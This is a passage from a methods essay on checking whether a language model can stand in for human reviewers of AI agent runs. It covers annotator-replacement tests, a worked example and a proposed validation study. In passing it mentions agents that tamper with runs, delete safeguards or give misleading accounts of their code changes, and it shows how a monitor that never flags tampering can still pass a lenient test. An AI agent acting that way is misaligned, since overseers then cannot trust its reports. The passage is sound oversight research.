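The researchers then set one person aside and check, on each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both. The model beats the person if its success rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The researchers repeat this for each person, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

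Suppose the model agrees better with the other reviewers on 12 of 100 items, the person does so on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count as successes for both, so the success rates are 82% for the model and 88% for the person, a gap of six percentage points. The model passes the comparison with this person if the allowance is 0.20 (p ≈ 0.006), but narrowly fails if it is 0.15 (p ≈ 0.052).

The choice of ε therefore strongly affects whether a model passes. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05. They suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers, giving the model the most leeway against the best reviewers because their time costs the most. This makes sense for a research budget, but less for oversight, where the harm from missing a deleted safeguard may far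 outweigh the price of an expert's afternoon. Calderon and colleagues do allow for a different ε when mistakes have serious consequences.

Imbalanced labels are a bigger problem for monitoring. Suppose 5 of 100 runs involve tampering, three reviewers label every run correctly, and the model never flags anything. The model ties with each reviewer on 95 runs and loses on five, which puts it five percentage points behind. With an allowance of 0.10, it would count as beating all three reviewers (p ≈ 0.012 each) and pass as their replacement.

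Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of this in ratings of how consistent summaries were with their source. People gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral, which passed, was the only model to give it about as often. The other models gave it about 30% of the time. The researchers propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that all three of them also worked on. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares the group's chance-corrected agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if the results clearly show that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The model that never flags tampering would fail, because no increase in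 disagreement is allowed when the three reviewers agree perfectly.

The newer test also doesn't require the same people to label every item. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. Few reviewers could read that many long traces, so being able to divide them among reviewers makes the test much more practical for agent runs. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, none of them about agent runs, the models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt. Using the best prompt for each combination raises this to 47%, but that overstates the models' performance because trying several prompts gives a model several chances to pass.

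One image dataset had an independent answer key, so the test's results could be checked against accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

A pass still depends on who the reviewers are. When reviewers barely agree with one another, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by matching the majority while disagreeing with a smaller group. If most reviewers are engineers and a few are product managers, the developer should run the test for each group separately. If the reviewers and the model make the same mistake, such as accepting an agent's misleading account of a code change, comparing their reviews won't reveal it.

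A proxy reader is more useful if it makes the same mistakes people do. If half of all people misread a field on a page, a model that always reads it correctly won't reveal the problem to the developer. The standard version of the newer test can pass such a model, because the model's answers may make the group more consistent. Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version that fails a model for raising agreement too much, which makes it better suited to reader tests.

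Neither version is enough for choosing between tools. A model could pass with both views while scoring slightly above people with one and slightly below them with the other, and the gap between its two scores would then differ from the human gap by the sum of those differences.

### A study that would validate a reader test

A validation study for a reader test should estimate the bias difference directly by having people and a model answer the same monitoring questions from the same competing views. The design below would do this for two views, such as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's compiled page and a page from another team.

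For each of the study's 66 agent runs, people who haven't seen either page write eight questions, and other people work out the answers from the full logs. Producing these 528 answers may well take more work than the rest of the study. A reader given no trace also answers the questions, to show how many can be guessed.

Thirty-three people who supervise agents in their own work each read 12 runs, six in each view. A program assigns the runs, views and order at random, so that three people read each run in each view and nobody sees the same run twice. In *AgentGUI*, participants took 90 to 145 seconds per question on average, depending on the interface. At that pace, 96 questions would take each person about three hours, or about 100 hours in total.

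The model reads every run in both views. The researchers choose the model, the prompt and the reading budget before anyone sees a score. Human reviewers and the model receive the same text, without links or search, so that any difference comes from the reader. A second version could give both kinds of reader the full log and a search tool, which would be closer to everyday use.

#### Why 66 runs

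For each run, the researchers subtract the human gap from the model gap. By the formula for comparing tools, the result is the difference in the model's bias between the views. They then average it over all the runs. The number of runs depends on how much this difference varies from run to run and how large a difference the developer can tolerate:

runs needed = 10.5 × (standard deviation ÷ tolerance)²

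The factor of 10.5 gives the study about an 80% chance of placing the whole 95% confidence interval within the tolerance if the true bias difference is zero. With a tolerance of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the study needs 10.5 × (0.25/0.10)² runs, which is 66 when rounded up. At six human readings per run and 12 readings per person, that requires 33 people.

The standard deviation is a guess, and an estimate from a pilot study should replace it. If the standard deviation turned out to be 0.35, the main study would need 129 runs and 65 reviewers. The calculation also leaves out differences between reviewers, so the final analysis should resample reviewers as well as runs when estimating the interval.

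A study could be much smaller if it only checked whether people and the model do better with the same view. If people really do better with one view by 0.15, about 22 runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the same standard deviation. That would be too few runs to check whether the model's results give the right size for the improvement.

#### What would count as failure

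The researchers should publish this rule before collecting any data. The reader test *fails* if the 95% confidence interval for the bias difference lies entirely above 0.10 or entirely below −0.10, or if people do significantly better with the view that the model ranks lower. It *passes* if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10 and people don't do significantly better with the lower-ranked view. Any other result leaves the test unvalidated.

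In the invented example at the start, the bias difference was 0.23. With 66 runs, its confidence interval would be about 0.17 to 0.29, so the reader test would fail even though people and the model both do better with view A. A developer who only cares about the ranking could choose a more lenient rule, but would have to choose it before seeing the results.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments with working agents show why the timing matters. After seeing the first results of an early comparison on the longest tasks, they extended it from 10 to 30 runs per condition. The additional runs showed the same effect, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp still call their p-values descriptive and say they have not run a confirmatory experiment, which would use a frozen system and tasks written by others.

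The three human answers to each question also show how well people using each view agree with one another. They are just enough for the newer annotator test, once someone has sorted free-text answers into categories. Zhou and colleagues similarly had three separate groups of people play the customers in the same tasks. On their 100-point index of resemblance to human customers, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0. Without the human score, we could not tell how much of the simulated customer's 24-point shortfall was due to the model.

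If the reader test passes, a developer can reasonably trust the direction of gaps larger than 0.10 between the model's scores for different views, as long as the views are similar to those in the study. People would still need to confirm a gap of 0.05. A new reading model, or a graph in place of a summary page, could change the bias, so the developer would need new human reviews before relying on the scores again.
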